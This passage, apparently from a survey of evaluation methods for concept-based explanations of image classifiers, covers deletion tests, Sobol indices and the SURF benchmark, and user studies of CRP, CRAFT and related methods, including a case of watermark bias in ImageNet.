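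A deletion test in this layer depends only on the order of the scores. If fur contributes 3 and eye contributes 1, scores of 3 and 1 get the same result as scores of 100 and 99, so the test can't detect that the second pair badly understates how much more fur matters.

Sobol indices also meet the condition when all contributions are positive, because squaring positive numbers keeps their order. They can fail it when a concept counts against the class. With contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the Sobol indices are 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29. The test therefore removes the negative concept second, which raises the logit from −1 to 1, whereas the best order removes it last.

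Fel and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a third test, C-μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts and correlates the output with the scores of the concepts removed. None of these results is about the quality of the concepts. Even a poor set of concepts has an optimal ranking, and the theorem uses the rebuilt activations in place of the original ones.

In earlier layers the scores can differ, so the tests can tell them apart. But when Fel and colleagues compared eight scores at four depths of a ResNet50, the scores did better on all three tests towards the end of the network, where the tests are least able to distinguish them.

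In a comparison that includes earlier layers, *FaCT* tests a new measure of concept contributions against Sobol indices and other scores. At each layer, all the scores used the same concepts, and the test covered 50 ImageNet classes with eight pictures each. The new measure did better, even when the test left out a few concepts that were active in almost every picture. But the researchers computed the Sobol indices with only 4 pairs of masks instead of CRAFT's 32, because there were at least 8,192 concepts and even 4 pairs took more than 32,000 runs per picture. Estimates from so few pairs are noisy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how Sobol indices perform on CRAFT's much shorter lists of concepts.

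### Does zero mean that the concept is gone?

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. One of their objections is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. Setting its amount to zero may not remove all of it and may also change other concepts.

Two reasonable ways of removing a concept can give different activations. Visser and colleagues used both in their study of class pairs such as beagle and foxhound. They set a concept's amount to zero and rebuilt the activations, but since rebuilding loses information, they also removed the concept's direction straight from the original activations. For a picture with activations (4, 3, 2), which contains two units of blade (2, 1, 0) and one of trunk (0, 1, 2), the results are:

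| How to remove "blade" | Remaining activations |
|---|---|
| set its amount to zero and rebuild | (0, 1, 2) |
| subtract everything that lies along the blade vector | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) |

The rebuild leaves the trunk intact, but the trunk shares the middle channel with the blade, so the activations still have a small component in the blade direction. Subtraction removes that component but damages the trunk. It also makes the first channel negative, which cannot happen in a network that replaces negative values with zero.

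Kumar and Ahuja also object that the altered activations may be unlike any the network produces from a real picture. A network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on features it should not have used.

This problem gets worse as the test removes more concepts. Removing one concept out of 25 may leave activations close to those of a real picture, but removing 24 almost certainly does not. The start of a deletion curve is therefore more reliable than its end, and the start of an insertion curve is the least reliable.

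The developers of concept methods have also each used a different test:

| Method | What its developers removed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels, painted grey | accuracy |
| MCD | pixels, filled in to match their surroundings | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels, masked inside the network | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept amounts, set to zero | logit of the class |

For this reason, their published results are not comparable. The problem also affects explanations that don't use concepts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks faithfulness criteria down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

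### Calculating the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), that does not change the picture or its activations. It calculates a logit for every class from the concept amounts and scores, then compares these logits with the model's own. The calculation is called a surrogate because it stands in for the model.

They require the surrogate to be simple, because it represents the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also require it to use every part of the explanation, including the scores, and the comparison to cover all classes, not only the predicted one.

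The formula comes from the last layer of a classifier, which multiplies the activations $h$ by a list of weights $f_i$ for each class $i$. Leaving out the constant, the logit is

$$y_i = h \cdot f_i = \lVert f_i \rVert \left( h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert} \right).$$

One can read this as an explanation with a single concept per class. The concept vector is the direction of $f_i$, and its score is the length of $f_i$. SURF applies the same form to any method's concepts:

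$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k} \, u_{i,k},$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the amount of the $k$-th concept of class $i$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its score. Kumar and Ahuja then compute the average absolute error of the logits, and convert both sets of logits into probabilities to get a second error:

$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \lvert p_i - \hat{p}_i \rvert.$$

This probability error lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives "beagle" 0.9 and "foxhound" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, the amount of probability that the surrogate shifts from "beagle" to "foxhound".

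To check SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The best used the model's own weights, as in the formula for $y_i$. The second kept its concept vectors but had random scores, and in the worst both the vectors and the scores were random. They compared SURF with the tests from the ICE and ConceptSHAP papers, on a ResNet-50 trained further on Caltech-101, a set of photos in 101 classes. The table gives the probability errors.

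| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| right vectors, random scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| random vectors, random scores | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts without using the scores, so replacing the scores with random ones doesn't change the result. ConceptSHAP's test adds a network with about a million weights, which can apparently learn to predict the classes even from random directions, so the test rated the worst explanation highest. A second version of this test, trained with a different loss, did not distinguish between the three explanations at all.

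### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, each with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. The table shows the results for the same ResNet-50. "Top class matched" is the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the model ranked the same class highest. The last row repeats the results for the fully random explanation.

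| Method | Probability error | Average logit error | Top class matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model. Even the sparse autoencoder's surrogate assigns, on average, about a fifth of the probability to different classes than the model does.

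Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the large errors. First, most of the methods fit a class's concepts only to pictures of that class, but SURF needs a logit for every class. For a photo of a piano, it therefore calculates a beagle logit from concepts that were fitted only to pictures of beagles. Second, most of the methods do nothing to ensure that the concepts reproduce the logits. MCD and HU-MCD do, but only with the help of the remainder, which Kumar and Ahuja left out because a user cannot interpret it.

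The sparse autoencoder has one shared set of 505 concepts for all 101 classes, so it largely avoids the mismatch between classes.

Most of the methods gained little or nothing from using more than five concepts. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD outperformed MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had reported a general advantage based on a deletion test.

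### Is CRAFT really no better than random?

CRAFT's surrogate picks the same top class as the model in 90.6% of pictures, compared with about 1% for guessing. But its probability error is almost the same as a random explanation's. Both results come from the same linear calculation, so an explanation can evidently rank the model's top class first and still have a very large error.

A surrogate can rank the classes perfectly and still get their probabilities wrong if its logits are on the wrong scale. Suppose the model gives one class a logit of 7 and each of the other 100 classes a logit of 0. The top class then has a probability of 0.92. If the surrogate's logits are all ten times too small, it gives the top class a logit of 0.7 and a probability of only 0.02, an error of 0.90.

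Sobol indices are likely to cause such an error. The indices discard the size of the effects, and CRAFT does not include instructions to multiply them by the concept amounts. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* states that CRAFT's concepts and indices came from the Xplique library and does not mention rescaling. For MCD and HU-MCD, however, Kumar and Ahuja set each score to the product of the class weights and the concept vector, which is already in the units of the logit.

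CRAFT's results fit this account. Its average logit error of 3.19 is almost the same as the random explanation's 3.17. For the random explanation, the error on the true class was about as large as the logit itself, as it would be if the surrogate always output zero. Nearly uniform probabilities would also produce an error close to 0.88 if the model's top-class probability was usually about 0.89.

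The random-scores check supports the same conclusion. Its error was 0.862 even though the concept vectors were perfect. We therefore cannot tell from an error of 0.878 whether CRAFT's concepts are poor or its scores are merely unsuitable as weights.

The 90.6% is not strong evidence in CRAFT's favour either, since perfect vectors with random scores reached 97.5%. A photo of a piano contains large amounts of the piano concepts, so "piano" can win whatever the scores are. The figure also depends heavily on the network:

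| Method | VGG11: probability error | VGG11: top class matched | InceptionV3: probability error | InceptionV3: top class matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ICE | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| MCD | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |

A difference in scale could explain the 8.4% only if it varied between classes, because shrinking every logit by the same factor would not change which class ranks first. CRAFT computes its indices for one class at a time and divides by the variance of that class's logit, which removes any difference in scale between classes. The failure could also come from the concepts, or from applying them to pictures of other classes.

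In a second task, a MobileNetV2 had to decide whether each of a list of attributes was present in celebrity portraits from CelebA. CRAFT's surrogate agreed with the expected answers only 19.6% of the time, worse than random guessing, while MCD's reached 96.6% and the sparse autoencoder's 81.9%. Much of CRAFT's failure may be because Sobol indices and NMF amounts are never negative, so without an added constant, their products cannot add up to the negative logit that means "absent".

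The benchmark's headline numbers therefore show only that a user cannot calculate the model's output from CRAFT's concept amounts and Sobol indices. SURF does not measure whether the indices correctly rank a class's concepts on pictures of that class. A fairer test of the concepts would keep CRAFT's vectors, score them in logit units as Kumar and Ahuja did for MCD, and judge each class's concepts on pictures of that class.

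Kumar and Ahuja's requirement is still reasonable for any explanation meant to account for the size of a prediction. It applies only to the last layer, where the link between concepts and logits is linear. They leave extending it to earlier layers for future work.

### Pictures in which the important parts are known

Another way to test an explanation is to use pictures whose important features are known. In 2019, Yeh and colleagues used artificial images of simple shapes, only five of which determined the class. Their method, ConceptSHAP, recovered all five, and the example images for each concept all contained the matching shape. It performed close to random in the SURF benchmark, but Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt a third-party version of its code. So finding the right concepts in simple images does not guarantee that the scores will reproduce the output of a network trained on photos.

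*FunnyBirds* (2023) offers a richer test, with 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, so no grey patch is left behind. The fall in the logit then measures how important the beak was to the model. Since every species has all five parts, removing one never turns a bird into a different species.

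Elisha and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test ConEx with a ResNet50. For each picture, they ranked the five parts by their scores in the explanation and by the actual fall in the logit, and calculated the correlation $\rho_n$ between the two rankings. The correctness score rescales the average over $N$ pictures so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n.$$

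A score of 0.5 means no relationship. One can undo the rescaling to see how strong the correlations were:

| Method | Correctness | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| IIA | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Score-CAM | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| RISE | 0.54 | 0.08 |

ConEx came first, but a correlation of 0.28 is weak. Its ranking of the parts often disagreed with the effect of removing them.

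ConEx did much better on the contrastivity test, which takes two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird and checks whether the explanation for each species favours that species' pair. ConEx scored 0.92 out of 1, and the next best method, IIA, scored 0.88. On completeness, which mainly tests whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction, ConEx scored 0.78 and Ablation-CAM 0.76.

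In this experiment, Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the five parts as its concepts, so they tested how it locates and scores concepts but not whether it would have found the right ones. They compared it only with ordinary heatmaps, so the FunnyBirds results don't yet show how ConEx compares with CRAFT, CRP or any other concept method.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with three concept methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos from 100 classes. They masked or revealed the concepts' regions and measured the area under the curve as a percentage.

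| | ResNet50: insertion (higher is better) | ResNet50: deletion (lower is better) | ViT-B: insertion | ViT-B: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 51.20 | 8.74 | 35.33 | 10.35 |
| MCD | 48.16 | 9.56 | 33.23 | 11.93 |
| ACE | 44.89 | 10.82 | 30.97 | 13.15 |
| ICE | 43.74 | 11.28 | 30.18 | 13.70 |

Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply here too, because masked photos don't resemble the training data. Elisha and colleagues tried filling the masked areas with several things, including black, random noise, blur and patches from other photos. The gaps between methods changed by less than 2%, so at least the choice of filler did not decide the outcome.

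It is hard to tell what decided the result, because the methods differ in their concepts, the regions they assign to them and their scores, and the test measures all of these together. On the vision transformer, every method's ranking came from TCAV scores, so ConEx's lead there must come from its concepts, their vectors or their regions.

### Indirect evidence about CRP

Neither the SURF benchmark nor the ConEx comparisons include CRP, and work from 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no independent tests of its concept scores. Some conclusions still follow from the mathematics.

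In many networks, only averaging and one linear step follow the last convolutional layer. Under LRP's basic rule, the relevance of a channel in that layer is its average activation times its class weight. This equals slope times amount, one of the four scores that Fel and colleagues proved optimal, so CRP's ranking of the channels would give the best possible deletion result. The channels' scores would also add up to the logit, apart from the constant bias term, and the error in a SURF test that included all the channels would be zero.

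But a perfect result for all the channels together says nothing about the few that a CRP chart shows.

Neither guarantee holds in earlier layers. CRP's scores there depend on the $z^+$-rule in the layers above. Sixt and colleagues criticised this rule for producing similar heatmaps for different classes. LRP does well in tests that cover up parts of an image, but these tests evaluate whole heatmaps, so the results support the scores of single channels only indirectly.

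Testing CRP's scores directly would be fairly simple, because CRP needs no reconstruction. An analyst can switch off one channel, record how far the logit falls, and compare the fall with the channel's relevance. Repeating this for many channels would show whether those with higher relevance also lower the logit more when switched off. Small disagreements would be hard to interpret, because switching off a channel may produce activations that no real picture would. If switching off a high-relevance channel left the logit unchanged, that would need an explanation, such as another channel supplying the same information.

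## Do these explanations help people predict a model or find its faults?

CRP and CRAFT both helped people in experiments run by their developers. People who saw CRP explanations were better at judging whether a black border had affected a prediction. People who studied CRAFT explanations were better at predicting the outputs of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. But a later repeat of the CRAFT experiment found no benefit. Other researchers found that most people do not object when a model's example snippets all show the same irrelevant background.

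### Spotting a black border

Achtibat and colleagues trained a fault into a classifier and tested whether people could detect it. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on ImageNet photos, adding a thick black border to the training pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes so that the border became a clue to the class. They trained a second VGG-16 with the border on every picture, which made the border useless as a clue.

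To confirm the difference, the researchers cropped the border off the test pictures. This lowered the first model's logit by 31.2% on average, and by at least 20% in every picture they used. The second model's logit changed by less than 2%. They therefore knew the right answer to every question in the study.

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and needed no knowledge of AI. Each saw explanations from only one method, for seven pictures from each model. All the pictures had the border, and participants had to decide from the explanation whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

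Four groups of 25 people saw one heatmap per picture. The CRP group instead saw the four most relevant channels of a late layer, each with a concept heatmap, masked snippets and a suggested name. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP, based on Shapley values | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
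| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, participants were right in 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of those where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants were more accurate with CRP than with any other method, and the differences were statistically significant.

Participants' ratings differed greatly from their performance. The group with integrated gradients was the most confident, although its answers were hardly better than guesses. Participants rated CRP the least clear, perhaps because it gave them more to take in. They rated LRP the clearest, so a developer who relied on clarity ratings would have chosen a method that barely helped participants.

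CRP users still blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. Such false alarms matter more when faults are rare. If the border affected 10 of 100 predictions, users with these error rates would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 25 others.

The suggested names make the result harder to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues generated them with MILAN, a program that describes sets of images in words, and corrected them by hand where necessary. The heatmap groups had no names to help them. If a name mentioned a border or a frame, a participant could have answered without studying the pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the concepts from that of the names.

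Participants also knew in advance which fault to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing people on model behaviour that nobody has described to them. They also found some of their own example explanations hard to read. For a photo of a koala, several of the most relevant channels were on the animal's face, but they could not clearly tell from the snippets what the channels responded to there.

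### Learning to predict a classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new picture, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and used it to test six heatmap methods with 1,150 online participants.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures, each with the model's prediction and an explanation. They then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures. They could look back at these first five pictures during the test but saw no explanations for the new ones, because an explanation that merely revealed the predicted class would have received a perfect score.

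The utility score compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained on the same pictures without them:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{P\big(\psi_{\text{with}}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi_{\text{without}}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for picture $x$, and $\psi(x)$ is the participant's guess. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The score does not depend on the picture's true label.

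A control group saw heatmaps that marked the visually striking parts of each picture and had nothing to do with the model. This comparison matters because coloured patches alone could produce a gain by making people look at the pictures more carefully.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, a classifier trained on biased pictures separates huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the predictions shown are wrong, so a participant who just names the animal will match the classifier's answer only half of the time. In the second, the classifier separates two plant families by their leaves. Leaf shape is not enough to identify the family, so participants have to find subtler clues, such as the veins or the leaf edge. The third uses photos of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confuses. Half of these predictions are also wrong.

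In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE on the benchmark. They also tested CRAFT without its concept heatmaps. This version shows only the concepts of the whole class, so it is a fairer match for ACE.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
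| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Simple gradient heatmap | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, people without explanations predicted the model correctly 61.6% of the time, averaged over the three sessions. With CRAFT, they reached 94.5%. CRAFT's utility of 1.53 is close to the maximum of 1.62 (1/0.616), which a group that predicted perfectly would have reached. The model's rule is easy to state, and snippets that all show snow would make it obvious.

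The concept heatmaps account for part of this gain. Without them, accuracy was 84.8%, so the snippets and scores alone put CRAFT slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. The heatmaps added less than two percentage points on leaves and made no useful difference on foxes. CRAFT also led only narrowly on leaves, with a utility of 1.15 compared with 1.13 for the simple gradient heatmap.

Fel and colleagues report the same numbers for the baseline, control and heatmap groups as the 2021 study by Colin and colleagues, so they evidently compared their new participants with the earlier ones. The benchmark was designed to allow this, but differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the scores. The two studies also share several researchers, so a repeat by another team would be valuable.

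### Why did no explanation help with the foxes?

Colin and colleagues looked for reasons why heatmaps fail in the fox scenario. They first considered faithfulness, which they measured with a deletion test on the pixels. Heatmaps were about as faithful on foxes as in the other scenarios, so a lack of faithfulness could not explain the failure. Among the methods tested, the more faithful ones even tended to be slightly less useful to people. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that an explanation will help anyone, though faithfulness still matters because an easily understood explanation may describe the model wrongly.

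They found that how much the heatmaps helped was more strongly linked to visual similarity. They compared the regions the heatmaps marked in each class, using a measure that approximates how similar two images look to people. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the regions looked very similar for foxes. In such cases, people need to know what the model responds to within those regions.

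In the fox scenario, people who had trained with CRAFT predicted the model correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% for those without explanations, although concept explanations are meant to supply the missing information. Either the missing information was not the only obstacle, or CRAFT's snippets did not supply it in enough detail. CRAFT factorises each class separately, so it may also have produced "fox ears" for both classes, which would not help a person decide between them. The contrastive scores from the beagle and foxhound study address this problem more directly, but nobody seems to have run them on the benchmark.

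### A repeat with a different result

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 465 participants and obtained very different scores for CRAFT. They compared CRAFT with ACE and their own method, VisionLogic. The original leaf pictures were no longer available, so they used pictures of otters and beavers instead.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
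|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Control heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who trained with CRAFT correctly predicted the model's output 60.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for people without explanations. In the original experiment, people who trained with CRAFT were correct 94.5% of the time. Both studies had small groups, with 35 people in the new CRAFT group, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 34 percentage point gap between the two CRAFT results.

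VisionLogic ranks the features that enter the last layer by their contribution to the logit of the predicted class. It then adds the features one at a time, counting their contributions to all the class scores, until the predicted class has the highest score. For a ResNet-50, one feature is often enough. To locate a feature in the image, the software blurs the area that a heatmap marks for it, enlarging that area until the feature's activation falls below a set threshold. It then draws a box around the blurred area.

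Geng and colleagues showed all three methods' explanations as boxes so that differences in presentation would not affect the comparison. But this format suits VisionLogic, which produces boxes anyway, and removes much of what distinguishes CRAFT. In the original experiment, CRAFT reached 1.38 without concept heatmaps, so most of its benefit came from showing people what the concepts were. If a box contains a patch of snow and part of a dog, the user has to guess which of them matters, as with an ordinary heatmap.

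Participants in the repeat also came from a different website and studied 5, 10 and 15 pictures in the three sessions. The fox task must also have changed, because people without explanations were right 85.7% of the time in the repeat, compared with 59.9% in the original. On otters and beavers, they were right 89.0% of the time, which left little room for any method to improve accuracy and limited utility to at most 1.12.

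Geng and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, as Fel and colleagues did in the first experiment. Still, the repeat shows that CRAFT's concepts fail to help people in at least one form of display. A team with no method of its own would have to run the husky scenario with CRAFT's full display of snippets, scores and concept heatmaps to find out whether the original gain was real.

In the repeat, many participants scored close to 100%, so the results did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the usual significance tests assume. Geng and colleagues switched to rank-based tests. With these, VisionLogic's lead was significant against every other group on huskies and wolves, and against ACE and CRAFT on otters and beavers.

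### How many concepts can a person use?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied methods that explain a model with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp". These methods need a probe dataset, a set of pictures in which people have labelled the concepts. Some explanations in the study used several hundred concepts or more.

To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 online participants photos of places with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked every concept they could see. The software then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four classes, and the class with the highest total counted as the prediction. The researchers had chosen photos for which the explanation was correct, so a participant who ticked the concepts without error would always have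 reached the model's answer. A fourth group saw ten example photos for each class and no concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists of labelled concepts, people took more time and missed a larger share of the concepts. Their predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and barely more accurate than with the example pictures.

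Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts. This recommendation comes mainly from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The ticking task did not go beyond 32, so the number is a reasonable guideline, not a measured limit on what people can understand. The participants also knew little about machine learning, so a developer looking for a fault may be willing to read a longer list than they were.

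CRAFT's usual 20 or 25 concepts per class are within the limit. A CRP display of four or five channels is well below it, but such a short list can leave out much of the decision. In one cat photo that Achtibat and colleagues analysed, the most relevant channel held only 5.8% of the layer's relevance, so at least nine channels would be needed to cover half of it.

### The probe dataset and hard-to-learn concepts

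Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an explanation can change completely with the probe dataset, even when the model and method stay the same. They used two common collections of labelled photos to explain a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of places. The explanation of "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but consisted of "plaything" and "road" with the other.

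Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the same problem when they labelled single units. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two probe datasets, including one labelled "pool table" with the first and "horse" with the second. TCAV's concept vectors also changed. For 32 concepts that appear in both datasets, the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers therefore advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

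Their other objection is to the concepts themselves. If a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, bathtubs should be at least as easy for it to recognise as bathrooms. To check this, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept was.

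The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the place classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five concepts used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The network may well use some of these objects, but an explanation based on them could also reflect things that merely tend to occur in bathrooms. A linear classifier can miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way, so a low score is a warning sign and does not prove that the network ignores the concept.

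CRP and CRAFT need no labelled concepts, but their snippets still depend on the chosen set of pictures, and so do CRAFT's concept vectors.

### Do people notice an irrelevant background?

In the border study, participants knew which fault to look for. Finding an unexpected fault is harder, because the user has to notice that the snippets share something irrelevant and then conclude that this is a problem.

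In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested how people judge such snippets. The 33 participants rated a fictional AI that decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Müller assembled all the snippets by hand to control exactly what they had in common.

For a photo of someone walking on the tracks, some sets of snippets showed other people walking on tracks. Other sets showed people doing various things on tracks, which would suggest that the AI had learned the more general and more useful idea of "being on the tracks". People rated these general sets lower than the walking sets, although Müller had expected them to rate both equally well. The general sets were rated about as low as sets in which everyone was doing the same wrong thing. People did notice when the snippets showed the wrong position relative to the tracks.

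*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) then included a feature that should not matter, the scene in the background. The 59 participants saw a photo with five snippets and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In some sets, all five snippets matched the photo in a given feature, and in others only two or three did. The AI should ignore the background, so participants should rate it higher when the snippets' backgrounds vary.

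| Feature | Rating if all snippets matched | Rating if they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants preferred snippets that matched in all three relevant features. Whether the backgrounds matched made no significant difference to their average rating: 40 of the 59 participants changed their rating by less than 5 points, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred varied ones. When the snippets disagreed about the distance to the tracks, participants on average preferred the background to stay the same, as if agreement in one feature could make up for disagreement in another.

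This happened even though a video had warned the participants that overly similar snippets may mean the AI will fail on other pictures. A user of CRP or CRAFT might therefore see a row of snippets with the same background and consider the model precise. However, the participants were rating performance, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. All the photos came from one railway testing site, so the backgrounds differed only in minor details. A striking background, such as snow behind every wolf, would be easier to notice.

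Cropping and masking can help by showing the background in its own snippet, but only if the model represents the background as a separate concept. If one concept combines a person with the scene around them, the user has to compare several pictures to see that the scene is always the same.

### Explanations and over-trust

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong prediction. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could switch from their own answer to an AI's suggestion. Among people without AI experience, those who saw a written explanation followed correct suggestions 76.7% of the time and wrong ones 73.3% of the time. The explanation made them more willing to follow the AI but hardly helped them tell when it was right. Among people with AI experience, bar charts misled most often, with 59.0% following wrong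 suggestions and 53.0% following correct ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures the effect of the AI's answer separately from that of the explanation. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer significantly improved their accuracy, to 49.8%. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was essentially unchanged at 48.8%, but their confidence had risen.

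Neither experiment used concept explanations, so they only show that the danger exists. Concept explanations would be worth testing for it too, since the CRP study measured whether people could spot a fault and the utility benchmark measured whether they could predict the model's output. A person might do well on both tasks and still accept too many wrong predictions at work, where checking each one takes time.

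### A watermark in ImageNet

In their best-documented search for a fault in a real dataset, Achtibat and colleagues analysed a photo that a VGG-16 had correctly classified as "safe". The ordinary heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle of the photo, where there was a watermark. They selected this band and ranked the channels of the tenth of 13 convolutional layers by their relevance inside it. The snippets for the top channels showed white strokes, mostly in written characters.

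To test how much the model relied on the watermark, they set the 20 most relevant channels in the region to zero, one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels supported the prediction, but the model still recognised the safe without them. It must also have used other features, so it should still recognise safes in photos without a watermark.

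They then looked for the classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was most relevant. Photos of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some so faint that people could easily miss them. The concept heatmaps showed that the channel's relevance fell on the lettering. A user who inspected only pictures of safes would not have learned that the problem affected so many classes.

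Removing the channel from the network to repair this fault could make the model worse at recognising pumas and spiderwebs, because it uses the channel for those classes too. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the model only for the affected classes.

Unlike the shovel and railway-signal explanations, this case includes an intervention. However, the intervention covered only one photo, and switching off 20 channels may remove more than the watermark. For the other classes, the evidence consists of snippets and heatmaps. Erasing the watermark from many photos and adding it to photos of unrelated objects would be a more direct test. If adding it made the model more likely to answer "safe" or "whistle", the fault would matter in practice.

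CRP is fast enough for this kind of search. On a single graphics card, collecting and masking the snippets for 50,000 photos took about 50 to 80 minutes, depending on the card. Afterwards, ranking the channels for a new photo and computing the main concept heatmaps took less than a second, and a regional analysis with all 512 channels of a layer took around ten seconds.

### Other uses of CRP to find faults

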